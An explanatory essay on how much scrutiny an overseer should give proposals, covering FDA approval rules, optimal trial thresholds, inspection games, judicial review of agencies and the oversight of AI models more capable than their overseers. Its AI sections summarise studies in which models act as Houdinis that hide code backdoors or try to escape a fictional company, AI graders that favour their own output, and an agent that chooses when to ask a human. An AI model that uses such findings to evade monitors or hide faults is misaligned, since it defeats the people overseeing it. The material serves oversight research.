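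### Conditional approval of drugs

The FDA responded to the AIDS protests by creating accelerated approval, under which a company can sell a drug on preliminary evidence while it runs a larger trial to confirm the benefit. In 2024 the agency approved seven drugs this way, six of them for rare diseases. NICE's similar "approval with research" had a weakness, which was that manufacturers might never do the research. According to Xu and colleagues, regulators such as the FDA now require a company to begin the confirmatory trial before it can receive conditional approval.

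In Xu and colleagues' model, doctors and patients learn nothing about a drug's efficacy from using it, so only a trial can show how well it works. Conditional approval is still useful because early sales help pay for the trial and lead to higher sales later. The company knows the trial's cost, but the regulator doesn't.

If the trial is certain to be cheap, the company needs no encouragement to run it, so the regulator should approve the drug for everyone during the trial if early use is worthwhile in itself, and otherwise for no one. If the trial may be too expensive for the company, the regulator should make a single offer that sets a share of the market during the trial and a standard for final approval. The regulator can reasonably offer early sales of a drug that will probably do slightly more harm than good, because without them nobody would find out whether it works. A better drug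 should not always get a larger share. In the researchers' calibrated example, the share rises with the drug's expected value, then falls because the company has enough reason to run the trial when the prospects of final approval are good, and finally jumps to the whole market once early use is worthwhile in itself.

The regulator may also promise to be lenient by committing to a final standard lower than the one it would choose after seeing the results. This always increases the risk of approving an ineffective drug. Xu and colleagues cite a study by Liu and others of 46 uses of cancer drugs that moved from conditional to final approval, 9 of which showed no statistically significant benefit in published research. Xu and colleagues estimate that conditional approval and leniency together could produce hundreds of millions of dollars of social value a year. That estimate depends on the regulator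 keeping its promises and on the company knowing no more than the regulator about whether the drug works.

### How much evidence a drug needs

Drug trials conventionally use a threshold that lets an ineffective drug pass 2.5 per cent of the time. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculated which threshold would do the least expected harm for each of 25 deadly diseases. It was between 23.9 and 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer, roughly ten times the conventional level, and between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer, which is stricter than the convention.

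An earlier version, by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, sets out the method. Approving an ineffective drug costs each patient 0.07, an estimate of the average harm from medical treatment on a scale where death is 1. Rejecting an effective drug costs each patient the severity of the disease, which is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. During the trial, an ineffective drug harms the participants who take it, while the delay to an effective drug harms everyone with the disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo assume that half of all drugs work, and then choose the size of the trial and the threshold together. Some of their results are:

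| Disease | Americans affected | Severity | Patients in each half of the trial | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 23,000 | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Liver cancer | 31,000 | 0.44 | 1,302 | 15.8% |
| Lung cancer | 290,000 | 0.45 | 1,373 | 14.6% |
| Prostate cancer | 3.7 million | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |
| Diabetes | 23.7 million | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |

Lung cancer affects nine times as many people as liver cancer and is about as severe, but its best trial is only 5 per cent larger. Diabetes affects six times as many people as prostate cancer, and its best trial is no larger. The logarithmic rule would add more review than this because it holds c fixed. For a common disease, most of the cost of a longer trial is the delay for patients outside it, so c grows with the number of patients, as pL does, and their ratio barely changes. This also explains why the deadliest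 disease in the table has the smallest trial.

Montazerhodjat and Lo also calculated what kind of disease the conventional threshold of 2.5 per cent would suit. In a trial with a 90 per cent chance of recognising an effective drug, that threshold would be best for a mild disease with about 17,500 patients.

The thresholds depend heavily on the assumption that half of all drugs work. If only one in ten did, the best threshold for a pancreatic cancer trial of the same size would fall from 28 per cent to about 8.5 per cent, still more than three times the conventional threshold. The figure of 0.07 is also an average and would be too low for a very toxic chemotherapy. When a drug's earlier trials provide evidence, Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest using it to replace both assumptions.

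## What changes when the proposer is more capable than the overseer

An overseer who knows less than the proposer gets less out of each hour of reading because she can't follow some of the steps and spends part of her time learning things the proposer takes for granted. The capability gap is the difference between what the proposer can devise and what she can evaluate unaided. In the model of review effort, a wider gap lowers D, so each hour catches a smaller share of the bad proposals that earlier hours missed.

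### More review, then none

Suppose that a bad proposal would slip through with an expected loss, pL, of 1,000 if nobody reviewed it, and that an hour of review costs 1. Good proposals bring an expected gain, (1 − p)G, of 400, so an overseer who couldn't review would veto. The logarithmic rule then gives these results as D falls:

| D | Hours of review | Expected loss after review | Expected net gain |
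|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 2 | 386 |
| 0.05 | 78 | 20 | 302 |
| 0.01 | 230 | 100 | 70 |
| 0.0076 | 267 | 132 | under 2 |
| 0.0075 | 0 (veto) | 0 | 0 |

Slower review leaves more bad proposals to catch, so the overseer should continue for longer. But the hours increase, and so does the loss that remains when she stops. At a D of 0.0075, the best possible review would take 269 hours and leave an expected loss of 133. Together these come to 402, which is more than the 400 she could gain, so she should veto at once. As the gap widens, her net gain shrinks gradually, while her hours of review climb to 267 and then drop suddenly to zero.

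If her default were to accept, she would also eventually stop reviewing, but she would accept the proposal instead of vetoing it. With an expected gain of 1,200, the best length of review peaks at 368 hours when D is about 0.0027. As D falls further, the best length shrinks, reaching zero when D is 0.001. At or below that value, she should accept the proposal unread, because an hour of reading would reduce the expected loss by no more than the hour costs.

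An overseer who doesn't notice the gap widening does worst. If she keeps to her usual 12 hours after D has fallen from 0.5 to 0.05, she misses more than half of the bad proposals and loses an average of 150, whereas a longer review would have gained 302. She may not be able to detect the change from her own results, because she will find fewer flaws whether the proposer is hiding them better or making fewer of them. Planting bad proposals among the real ones can show which is happening only if the planted flaws are as hard to find as the proposer's own, and a person at the overseer's level may not be able to write such flaws.

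The example's most doubtful assumption is that only D changes. A more capable proposer probably also makes fewer mistakes. If bad proposals became a tenth as common, pL would fall to 100, and the overseer should accept without reading even at a D of 0.0075, for an average gain of at least 300. She should end up vetoing only if the difficulty of checking proposals grows faster than their reliability, or if the possible loss grows with the proposer's abilities.

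The example also assumes that she would find any flaw given enough hours. If a tenth of bad proposals had flaws she could never find, she should switch to vetoing sooner, at a D of about 0.011. Finally, the example assumes that she can't change D. The proposal is worth nothing to her at a D of 0.0075 and 302 at a D of 0.05, so a tool that raised D from 0.0075 to 0.05 would be worth up to 302 per proposal.

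### Measuring the gap with games

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well weaker AI models oversee stronger ones. They set up games between a Guard, which tries to catch or stop misbehaviour, and a Houdini, which tries to get away with it. They then rated the players by the Elo system from chess, in which the difference between two ratings gives the chance of winning:

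chance that the Guard wins = 1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400)),

where H and G are the two players' ratings. Equal players each win half the time, and a Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in eleven. Every model received one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini, fitted to the results of all the pairings. Engels and colleagues compared these with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

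Below some minimum, general ability was expected to make no difference to a model's skill at a game. Above that minimum, skill was expected to rise linearly with general ability and then level off. A simple counting game, in which two players take turns adding between one and four to a running count and whoever reaches 21 wins, followed this pattern. Once a model has found the winning strategy, more general ability doesn't improve its play.

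The four oversight games are more complicated. The success rates below are estimates for a Houdini whose general rating is 400 points above the first Guard's.

| Game | The Guard's task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two opposed debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As five villagers, identify and vote out one hidden killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program that passes its tests | 10.0% |
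| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

A judge who picked a side at random in Debate would be right half the time, while a random player would almost never win the other games, so Debate's much better figure can't be compared directly with theirs.

The rates already include the benefit of what Engels and colleagues call nested scalable oversight. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next, until the chain reaches the target. Every stage has to succeed. Suppose a Guard has a 200-point advantage over a Houdini of the same general ability, and the target is 500 points above the first Guard. Direct oversight would succeed 15 per cent of the time. With one model in between, each stage would succeed 43 per cent of the time, and both would succeed 18 per cent of the time. With two in between, the overall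 success rate would fall to 16 per cent. The estimates in the table use the best number of stages for each game and assume that failure at one stage doesn't make failure at the next more likely.

The low success rates don't all mean that stronger models hide their misbehaviour better. In Debate and Wargames, a Houdini's general ability made almost no difference to its results, while a more capable Guard did better. In Backdoor Code, stronger Houdinis did win more often, but mainly because they more often wrote a backdoor that worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to escape the Guard's notice than those of weaker Houdinis. In the review model, this looks more like a rise in p than a fall in D.

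We also can't estimate D from the games, because they don't compare short reviews with long ones. The Houdinis misbehaved because Engels and colleagues told them to, the backdoors were often obvious to humans, and all the overseers were AI models from early 2025 or earlier. The ranking of the games is probably more reliable than the percentages. Oversight worked best where the task favoured the overseer from the start and where extra ability helped the overseer more than the proposer.

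*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes a more recent test in which weak overseers have a safe default. An AI agent rates several possible actions by how useful it expects them to be, always including a cautious baseline such as doing nothing. Several weaker overseers then score the same actions. For each action, the system adds up how far the overseers' scores differ from their scores for the baseline, multiplies the total by a number λ, and subtracts the result from the agent's rating. The system takes the action with the highest remaining score.

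The system adjusts λ after each action, depending on whether the action caused harm. If the target is at most 5 per cent harmful actions and the adjustment step is 0.1, one harmful action raises λ by 0.095 and one harmless action lowers it by 0.005, so nineteen harmless actions cancel out one harmful one. When λ is high enough, the system always chooses the baseline, much as the overseer in the numerical example ends up vetoing everything. On a modified set of software-repair tasks, weaker overseers constrained a stronger agent that was working against them, and the rate of harm stayed close to the target.

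The overseers in this system only have to score the agent's plan differently from doing nothing; they don't have to understand it. If they all score a harmful action the same as doing nothing, the action incurs no penalty, regardless of the value of λ. The method also requires each harm to be observed soon after it happens, and it controls the average rate of harm, so it suits an agent that makes thousands of small decisions better than one that proposes a single irreversible step.

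### Accepting a proof that nobody understands

If a proposal comes with a certificate, the overseer can check it no matter how much more capable the proposer is. For example, on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. It was about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for formal proofs, which a computer checks down to the foundations of mathematics (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

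Alpöge released no version of the proof for people to read. He explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). At ten pages an hour, one reading would take 25,000 hours. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that an independent program checked the whole formal proof in under 28 minutes.

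The day after the release, the people who develop Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) follows four tests that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out nine days earlier, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. **The formal statement says what mathematicians mean.** The Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted its wording.
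2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
3. **The code proves that statement and not a similar one.** Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version.
4. **The proof is valid.** Several checking programs, by different people and in different programming languages, accepted it.

Using several checkers guards against shared blind spots. Lean had contained a bug that affected its soundness, so relying on one checker would have left some doubt. Two of the other checkers have been formally proven not to accept false proofs, assuming standard set theory is sound. The checkers also worked on an inert copy of the proof, so any malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere with them.

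Computers can carry out nearly all of this, but someone still has to understand the statement. Buzzard gives an example of code that seems to express Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, so the code makes a false claim, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would never accept a proof of it, so this mistake would be discovered. A statement that is true but weaker than the intended one is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof.

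OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical papers in October 2026, many with Lean code. Buzzard estimates that for about 38 of 290 theorems with such code, the code didn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary, and OpenAI never claimed that it proved more. An overseer who accepted such a paper's main theorem because the paper came with Lean code would have been relying on evidence for a different theorem.

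The statement itself can be long. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully. He thought the best evidence that they were right was that the proof worked, since a careless definition would probably have made the theorem false. A working proof is therefore good evidence against accidental mistakes in the definitions.

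Accepting the Riemann proof didn't make it easier to understand. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo who ran his own checks, started writing a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. The 22 November version, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), is 265 pages long and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other claims, none of which it proves outright. Mathematicians can rely on the theorem, but they can't yet adapt the proof's methods to other problems.

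Outside mathematics, a certificate usually covers only part of what the overseer cares about. A payment program proven never to lose a cent could still pay the wrong person. But partial coverage can help a lot. In the numerical example, a certificate that excluded nine tenths of the bad proposals would lower pL from 1,000 to 100, and the overseer could accept a proposal that she would otherwise have vetoed. Certificates help most when it is easier for the overseer to say exactly what she wants than to check whether she has got it. A new drug can't be certified safe in this way, because nobody can write a formal statement of "safe for patients" and prove it from the drug's chemistry.

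### Using AI to review AI

When no certificate is available, the overseer can raise D by getting help from a reviewer closer to the proposer's level. According to Torres, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had no formal version, the same week as Alpöge's release. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it. A person reading ten pages an hour would have needed 94 hours to read it once.

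AI reviewers have weaknesses too. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real work tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A model that can't yet do a task to that standard may also miss faults in the work that a good employee would notice.

Models can also favour their own output when they grade it. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that greater capability did not reduce this bias and could make it worse. An overseer who asks a model to compare its own proposal with a person's may therefore get the wrong answer when the person's is better. The bias may be smaller for some kinds of work. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, had models with different trained characters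 score the same stories. The scores depended on the judge's character, but judges favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly. This result may not carry over to finding errors in code, because the quality of a story is partly a matter of taste.

Choosing a reviewer from a different company would reduce favouritism, but the two models might still overlook the same flaws. Suppose an AI reviewer raises D from 0.0075 to 0.05. If it could eventually find every flaw, the overseer's expected net gain would rise from zero to 302. If 20 per cent of bad proposals had flaws that neither she nor the AI could ever find, the gain would be 106. The gain would fall to zero at about 31 per cent, where vetoing without asking would be just as good.

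An overseer can estimate what share of flaws an AI reviewer catches by testing it on old proposals whose flaws took people a long time to discover, provided it didn't learn about those flaws in training. She can also ask the reviewer to point to a specific error rather than give an overall verdict. She may be unable to find a fault in a long calculation herself, but able to confirm it in a few minutes once someone points to the line. This protects her against false alarms, but if the reviewer reports no errors, she has nothing to confirm.

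### How good advice can end an inquiry too soon

An overseer with an AI adviser usually sees its advice before deciding how much to investigate on her own. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) ask whether this advice can make her final decisions worse, even if it is accurate and she interprets it correctly. They measure the quality of a decision by its expected payoff, without subtracting the effort of investigating.

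If there are only two possible states, such as a good proposal and a bad one, the advice never lowers the average quality of the overseer's decisions. Chen and colleagues prove this for any set of options and any payoffs, as long as the cost of an investigation equals the amount by which it is expected to reduce some measure of uncertainty. With two states, a single probability describes everything she believes. Advice can change that probability and reduce how much she investigates, but it can't make her investigate the wrong question.

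With three states, it can. Chen and colleagues give an example of a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient:

| Patient's condition | Share of patients | Payoff from treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 30% | 1 |
| Treatment harmful | 60% | −3 |
| Severe | 10% | 3 |

Withholding treatment always has a payoff of zero. Without advice, the doctor finds it worthwhile to investigate. Her decisions then have an average payoff of 0.364, and subtracting 0.244 for her investigations leaves 0.120.

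Now suppose that an AI system identifies every severe case without error. The doctor treats those patients, which gives an average payoff of 0.3 across all patients. Among the others, treatment would harm two in three and slightly help one in three. Even a perfect investigation would gain only a third of a unit per patient, which is too little to justify investigating, so she stops investigating and treats none of them. The average payoff of her decisions falls from 0.364 to 0.300, or by 17.6 per cent, because some low-risk patients who would have been treated no longer are.

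The same arithmetic applies to an overseer whose default is to accept. Suppose that 60 per cent of proposals are good and gain 3, 30 per cent are mildly harmful and lose 1, and 10 per cent are severely harmful and lose 3. Without advice she investigates, and the average payoff of her decisions is 1.564. If an AI reviewer flags every severely harmful proposal, she vetoes those and accepts the rest without investigating. The average payoff falls to 1.5 because she now accepts every mildly harmful proposal, even though she no longer accepts any severely harmful ones.

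Her choice is reasonable, because her payoff after subtracting the effort of investigating rises by 0.18. The advice is therefore an improvement if that effort matters as much as the quality of the decision. The two may not matter equally when they affect different people. For example, a reviewer at a software company saves her own time, but the company's customers suffer the mild harms. An overseer with other proposals waiting has a better reason to count the saved hours, because she can use them to review those proposals.

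Even when advice doesn't stop an overseer from investigating, it can draw her attention to the wrong distinction. In another example, someone sorts cases into three important categories and a routine one. A hint that a case is probably routine leads her to put less effort into telling the important categories apart, and lowers the quality of her decisions by about 0.6 per cent.

Making the advice more informative doesn't reliably solve the problem. Chen and colleagues show that wherever harmful advice is possible, quality can fall and then rise as the advice improves, because perfect advice would make further inquiry unnecessary. They also show that making advice easier to interpret can lower quality, since the overseer may then skip a more valuable inquiry of her own. A company that introduces an AI reviewer should therefore record how often its human reviewers still open files, run tests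 and look things up, as well as how often they agree with the AI.

The theorem for two states gives less protection than it might seem to, because real proposals can be bad in many ways and most overseers care which way. The theorem also assumes that the overseer knows how reliable the advice is. An overseer who trusts an AI reviewer more than it deserves can make worse decisions even when there are only two states.

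### Judges who can't check the science

An overseer might study the subject herself instead of relying on certificates or advisers. American judges argued in the 1970s over whether they should do this. Federal courts can strike down an agency's regulations, but most judges are not scientists or engineers, and agencies employ both.

In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the federal appeals court in Washington voted five to four to uphold Environmental Protection Agency rules that phased down lead additives in petrol. Ethyl, which made such additives, had argued that the evidence of harm to health was too weak. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote the majority opinion. Chief Judge David Bazelon and Judge Harold Leventhal joined it, and each also wrote separately about how judges should review decisions that rest on science.

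Bazelon thought judges without technical training would be dangerously unreliable at weighing scientific evidence. He wanted courts to concentrate on agencies' procedures. A court could require an agency to disclose its evidence, explain its reasoning and respond to critics. Scientists and the public could then find mistakes that a judge would miss.

Leventhal replied that judges had a duty to learn enough of the science to follow an agency's argument and notice its flaws. He didn't expect them to become experts or to choose between rival theories. Congress had asked the courts to decide whether an agency had acted unreasonably, and a judge couldn't do that without understanding the decision. Leventhal thought no judicial review would be better than courts approving decisions they hadn't really examined.

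The two had already taken these positions in a case about car emissions. Leventhal (1973), in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, examined the agency's method for predicting whether manufacturers could meet a new standard in time, and the court sent the decision back to the agency. Bazelon agreed with the result, but wrote that he didn't know enough about the technical questions to say whether the agency's method was valid.

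Under Bazelon's approach, a judge can tell whether an agency ignored its critics without knowing any chemistry, so the capability gap hardly matters. But an agency can follow every procedure and still be wrong, and the approach catches such errors only if someone outside the agency can find them and has a reason to try. In the dispute over lead, the additive makers had scientists, money and a strong interest in exposing any mistake by the agency. When the proposer knows more than all its possible critics, a fair hearing may reveal very little.

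In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), the Supreme Court restricted Bazelon's approach by ruling that judges generally can't demand more procedures than the law requires. That decision was about the powers of courts and didn't settle which kind of review catches more errors.

Whether Leventhal's approach is worth the effort depends on how much study improves the overseer's judgement and how often she can use what she learns. Suppose 100 hours of study would raise the D of the overseer who vetoes everything from 0.0075 to 0.05. Each later proposal would be worth 302 to her, so the first one would justify the study. If the same study raised her D only to 0.01, each proposal would be worth 70, and she would need at least two in the same field. Judges on the Washington court hear many challenges to federal regulations, which makes study more worthwhile, but the next case may be about nuclear waste instead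 of lead. If the proposer is so much more capable than the overseer that study leaves her D at 0.0075, study isn't worthwhile however many proposals she sees.

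## When the proposer adapts to the review rule

So far, we have assumed that the share of bad proposals, p, doesn't depend on how the overseer reviews them. That is reasonable when the proposer can't foresee the review or can't change the proposal in response. But when proposers know the review rule and can adapt to it, the rule affects p. The FDA's scrutiny doesn't change how toxic a drug is, but it can affect which drugs a company submits and how much the company tests them first. Similarly, a programmer who knows that reviewers read only changes of more than 200 lines can split a doubtful change into shorter ones.

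### How much review removes the temptation

In the simplest model, which game theorists call an inspection game, a proposer chooses between submitting a good proposal and a bad one. Compared with a good proposal, a bad one gains him 1 if it passes and costs him 4 if the overseer catches it. A review catches 80 per cent of bad proposals. If she reviews a share r of all proposals, picking them at random, a bad proposal gains him on average

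(1 − 0.8r) × 1 − 0.8r × 4 = 1 − 4r.

The proposer's expected gain from submitting a bad proposal falls to zero when the overseer reviews 25 per cent of proposals, so reviewing slightly more than that removes the temptation. She has to pick them at random, because if she read every fourth proposal, he would submit the bad ones in between.

Now suppose that a review costs her 1, that accepting a bad proposal loses her 50, and that good proposals are valuable enough for her to accept whatever she doesn't review. A review saves her 0.8 × 50 × p, or 40p, on average, so it is worth making only if more than 2.5 per cent of proposals are bad. If she reviewed everything, he would submit nothing bad and her reviews would be wasted. If she then stopped reviewing, he would submit only bad proposals. In equilibrium she reviews 25 per cent of proposals and 2.5 per cent are bad, because at those rates neither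 of them can gain by changing. In general, if a bad proposal that passes gains him g, a caught one costs him s, and a review catches a share t,

review rate = g/(t(g + s)), and share of bad proposals = c/(tL).

| Situation | Share reviewed | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | 25% | 2.5% |
| A bad proposal loses the overseer 500 instead of 50 | 25% | 0.25% |
| A caught proposal costs the proposer 9 instead of 4 | 12.5% | 2.5% |
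| A review catches 40% instead of 80% | 50% | 5% |

Each side's behaviour depends on what the other stands to gain or lose. When the overseer has more at stake, the proposer knows that the overseer has a stronger reason to review, so the share of bad proposals falls and the review rate stays the same. When the proposer faces a harsher penalty, the overseer can review less often, but the number of bad proposals doesn't change.

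If the probability that a proposal is bad, p, were fixed, the overseer would review everything when p was above 2.5 per cent and nothing when it was below. A tenfold rise in her possible loss would cut that threshold to 0.25 per cent, so higher stakes could only lead to more review. Most overseers face both honest mistakes and deliberate attempts to pass bad proposals. If honest mistakes alone made 3 per cent of proposals bad, she should review everything, which would also deter the deliberate attempts.

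No review rate deters the proposer if a review catches less than 20 per cent of bad proposals. He would then gain from submitting a bad proposal even if the overseer reviewed every one, so she should expect only bad proposals and veto them unread. A widening capability gap can therefore end deterrence suddenly. A larger penalty can restore it. With a penalty of 19, a catch rate of just over 5 per cent is enough.

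The overseer does much better if she can commit to a review rate. In equilibrium, her combined loss from reviews and missed harms is 1.25 per proposal. If she commits to reviewing slightly more than 25 per cent of proposals, the proposer submits nothing bad and her loss falls to about 0.25. Her reviews will then never find anything, which makes them look like a waste of money, but if a manager cuts them for that reason, the proposer will again be tempted to submit bad proposals.

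### How close review can weaken initiative

In the inspection game, more review never makes the proposer behave worse. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, note that this is typical of models in which both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, such as cheating on taxes. They instead study a subordinate who has to work to find a worthwhile project before he can propose one.

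"Formal and Real Authority in Organizations" distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. A superior with formal authority can overrule any proposal, but if she hasn't learned enough to choose for herself, she approves what her subordinate suggests, because his favourite project usually benefits her too and she might pick a worse one. The subordinate then has real authority. If she investigates, she may replace his favourite with her own, and that prospect gives him less reason to look for projects.

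Suppose the superior's favourite version of a project would bring her 10 and the subordinate's favourite would bring her 6. He values his own favourite at 1 and hers at 0.6, and his chance of finding a project equals the reward he expects from one. If she never investigates, he always finds a project and she gets 6. If she investigates half the time, he finds a project 80 per cent of the time and each one brings her 8 on average, so she expects 6.4. If she always investigates, he finds one only 60 per cent of the time, and she expects 6 before subtracting anything for the investigations. If he valued her favourite at only 0.2, investigating half the time would lower her expected gain to 4.8, and always investigating would lower it to 2.

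The overseer would therefore like to promise to investigate less, but once a proposal arrives she is tempted to look. Aghion and Tirole suggest that she can build a reputation for overruling people only when it matters, or take on more subordinates than she can supervise closely. She would be better off spending the time on leisure than overloading herself, they note, but nobody would believe a promise to do that.

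The subordinate can also influence how much the overseer learns. If their interests differ enough, he may withhold information that would make investigating easier. He may also wait until close to a deadline to submit a project she would dislike, leaving her less time to find that out, so a late proposal can be a reason for suspicion.

All this assumes that the proposer's favourite project would not harm the overseer. If some projects would harm her, she can withhold approval until he shows, with evidence she can verify, that his proposal is harmless. Without that protection, an overseer who approves by default relies entirely on the proposer's interests being close to her own.

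### When the proposer pays for the evidence

In Wald's test, the overseer makes the checks herself, but a drug company runs and pays for its own trials. In *Research and the Approval Process*, Henry and Ottaviani (2019) divide Wald's problem between two players. A company pays for research and benefits from approval whether or not the product is good. Everyone can see the results, and a regulator, who pays nothing for the research, decides whether to approve the product.

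The earlier example of Wald's test shows what happens. As before, a good product passes two thirds of its checks and a bad one a third, half of all products are good, and approval gains the regulator 1 or loses her 9. Suppose that approval is worth 200 to the company and each check costs it 7. The company stops testing when its prospects no longer justify another check, so its stopping point depends on how many net passes she requires:

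| Net passes required | Company gives up at | Good products approved | Bad products approved | Regulator's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 net failures | 76% | 4.8% | 0.17 |
| 5 | 2 net failures | 76% | 2.4% | 0.27 |
| 6 | 1 net failure | 50% | 0.8% | 0.22 |
| 8 | 1 net failure | 50% | 0.2% | 0.24 |
| 9 | No testing at all | 0% | 0% | 0 |

If the company could make only one request, which the overseer had to accept or reject for good, it would stop testing at four net passes, the fewest that make approval better than rejection. She would do best by requiring five. Requiring more than five would stop more bad products, but it would make the company abandon too many good ones after a single early failure.

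She has to commit to five net passes in advance. Once a product has them, approving it is worth 0.70 to her, but asking for three more would be worth 0.92, since the company pays for the checks. If delay doesn't hurt her, she can always gain by asking for more, and a company that expects this will never start. Henry and Ottaviani prove that a regulator who can commit chooses a more lenient standard than one who can't, and that both she and the company are better off for it. They suggest that American drug law moved in this direction. The 1938 law let the FDA ask for more evidence, and after the 1962 amendments the agency could set standards before the research began.

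They also compare how well these arrangements serve society, including the company. If research is free and immediate, a regulator who commits to a standard makes no errors of either kind. If research is costly enough, society does better when the company chooses when to make its single request. The company gives up too early under every arrangement, but it continues longest under this one.

The regulator can do better still if the standard depends on how the tests have gone. McClellan's *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms* (2022) finds that she should start with a fixed standard and lower it only when the evidence becomes so poor that the company would otherwise quit. She then lowers it just enough to keep the company testing, and never raises it if the results improve. If the evidence falls below a fixed level, she lets the company quit.

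In the example, she could require eight net passes but reduce this to five if failures ever outnumber passes. The company would then give up only at two net failures, and her average payoff would rise from 0.27 to 0.33. A product with a bad start would face an easier test than one with a good start. The company would have ended its research under the stricter test, so the easier one keeps it going, though this looks unfair. However, about 3 per cent of the products she approves at five net passes are bad, compared with 0.4 per cent at eight.

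The rule changes if the company privately knows how promising its product is. McClellan shows that the regulator may then offer a fast track, with a low initial standard that jumps if the trial results fall to a certain level. A company that exaggerated its confidence is more likely to lose the low standard, so the offer appeals mainly to companies that were telling the truth. Both findings require a regulator who keeps her promises and a company that can't hide its failed trials.

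### Who decides to submit

Carpenter and Ting found that firms had submitted to the FDA 16.7 per cent of the 16,723 drugs that had reached human testing and had reliable records. The firms had abandoned the rest or left their status unresolved. The agency's errors therefore depend partly on what firms expect it to do.

In Carpenter and Ting's model, a firm knows more than the regulator about its product at the start. It can run up to two public experiments, and at each point it can submit the product, continue or withdraw. The regulator wants a higher standard than the firm does. Firms with the most favorable private information and an early success tend to submit first, while weaker ones experiment further or withdraw. The regulator can discourage the worst products, but she can't separate those just above her standard from those just below, so the average quality of the products she approves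 is often only just high enough to meet it.

When the price of an application rises, firms with weak products are less willing to pay it, so the regulator trusts the applications she receives more and accepts a larger share of them. She wrongly rejects fewer good products, but she also approves a larger share of the bad ones that still arrive.

The model predicts more bad approvals after a short period of research for firms that can experiment cheaply, usually the large ones, and more after long research for firms whose experiments are expensive. Carpenter and Ting report that FDA data support the counterintuitive prediction that larger firms' products sometimes lead to fewer errors. They could test this only for bad approvals, because the data rarely show which rejected drugs would have been good.

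### Demanding a costly explanation

Judges often ask an agency to justify a regulation at length, even when they can't assess the science. Judge Leventhal, who wanted judges to study the science, coined the term "hard look" for this kind of review. He meant that the agency should have looked hard at the problem, but lawyers later used the phrase for the court's own scrutiny. Critics call this kind of review theatre, arguing that a judge who can't evaluate the decision can't evaluate the explanation either.

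Stephenson (2006), in *A Costly Signaling Theory of Hard Look Review*, argues that demanding a thorough explanation of a regulation can help a court even if it understands none of the explanation. Writing one takes an agency a lot of time and money, so an agency will do it only for a regulation it values highly. If the agency's interests overlap with the court's, such a regulation is also more likely to be acceptable to the court. The judges only need to gauge how much work went into the document from its length, detail and polish.

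Suppose that half of an agency's proposed regulations are worth 10 to it, and 70 per cent of those are good for the public. The other half are worth 2 to it, and only 20 per cent are good. If the court can't tell the two kinds apart, 45 per cent are good, and a court that considers upholding a bad regulation as serious as striking down a good one should strike them all down. If the court demands an explanation that costs the agency 5 to write, the agency will propose only the first kind, and the court should uphold them.

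The argument needs both of Stephenson's assumptions. If the agency gained most from regulations that harmed the public, it would explain those, just as the proposer in the inspection game would explain his bad proposals. Explanations must also stay costly, because if an AI system could write an equally impressive one at a cost of 1, the agency would explain both kinds of regulation and the court would be back to 45 per cent.

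An overseer could instead demand something that takes much more effort from proposers who don't understand their own proposals. Suppose AI makes it easy to write technical papers without understanding them, and a conference responds by requiring a video of an author explaining each paper. An author who understands a proof can explain it in an afternoon, while one who doesn't has to learn it first or rehearse a script. But a video would show only that the author understands the paper, and AI might also make convincing scripts easy to produce. A limit on submissions per author would be harder to get around, because each weak paper would take the place of a better one the author could have submitted.

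### An AI that decides when to ask

A proposer may also control whether the overseer sees a proposal. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models an AI agent that at each step either acts on its own ("play") or defers to a human ("ask"). The human simultaneously chooses to "trust" or "oversee". She can correct or stop the action only if the agent asks and she oversees.

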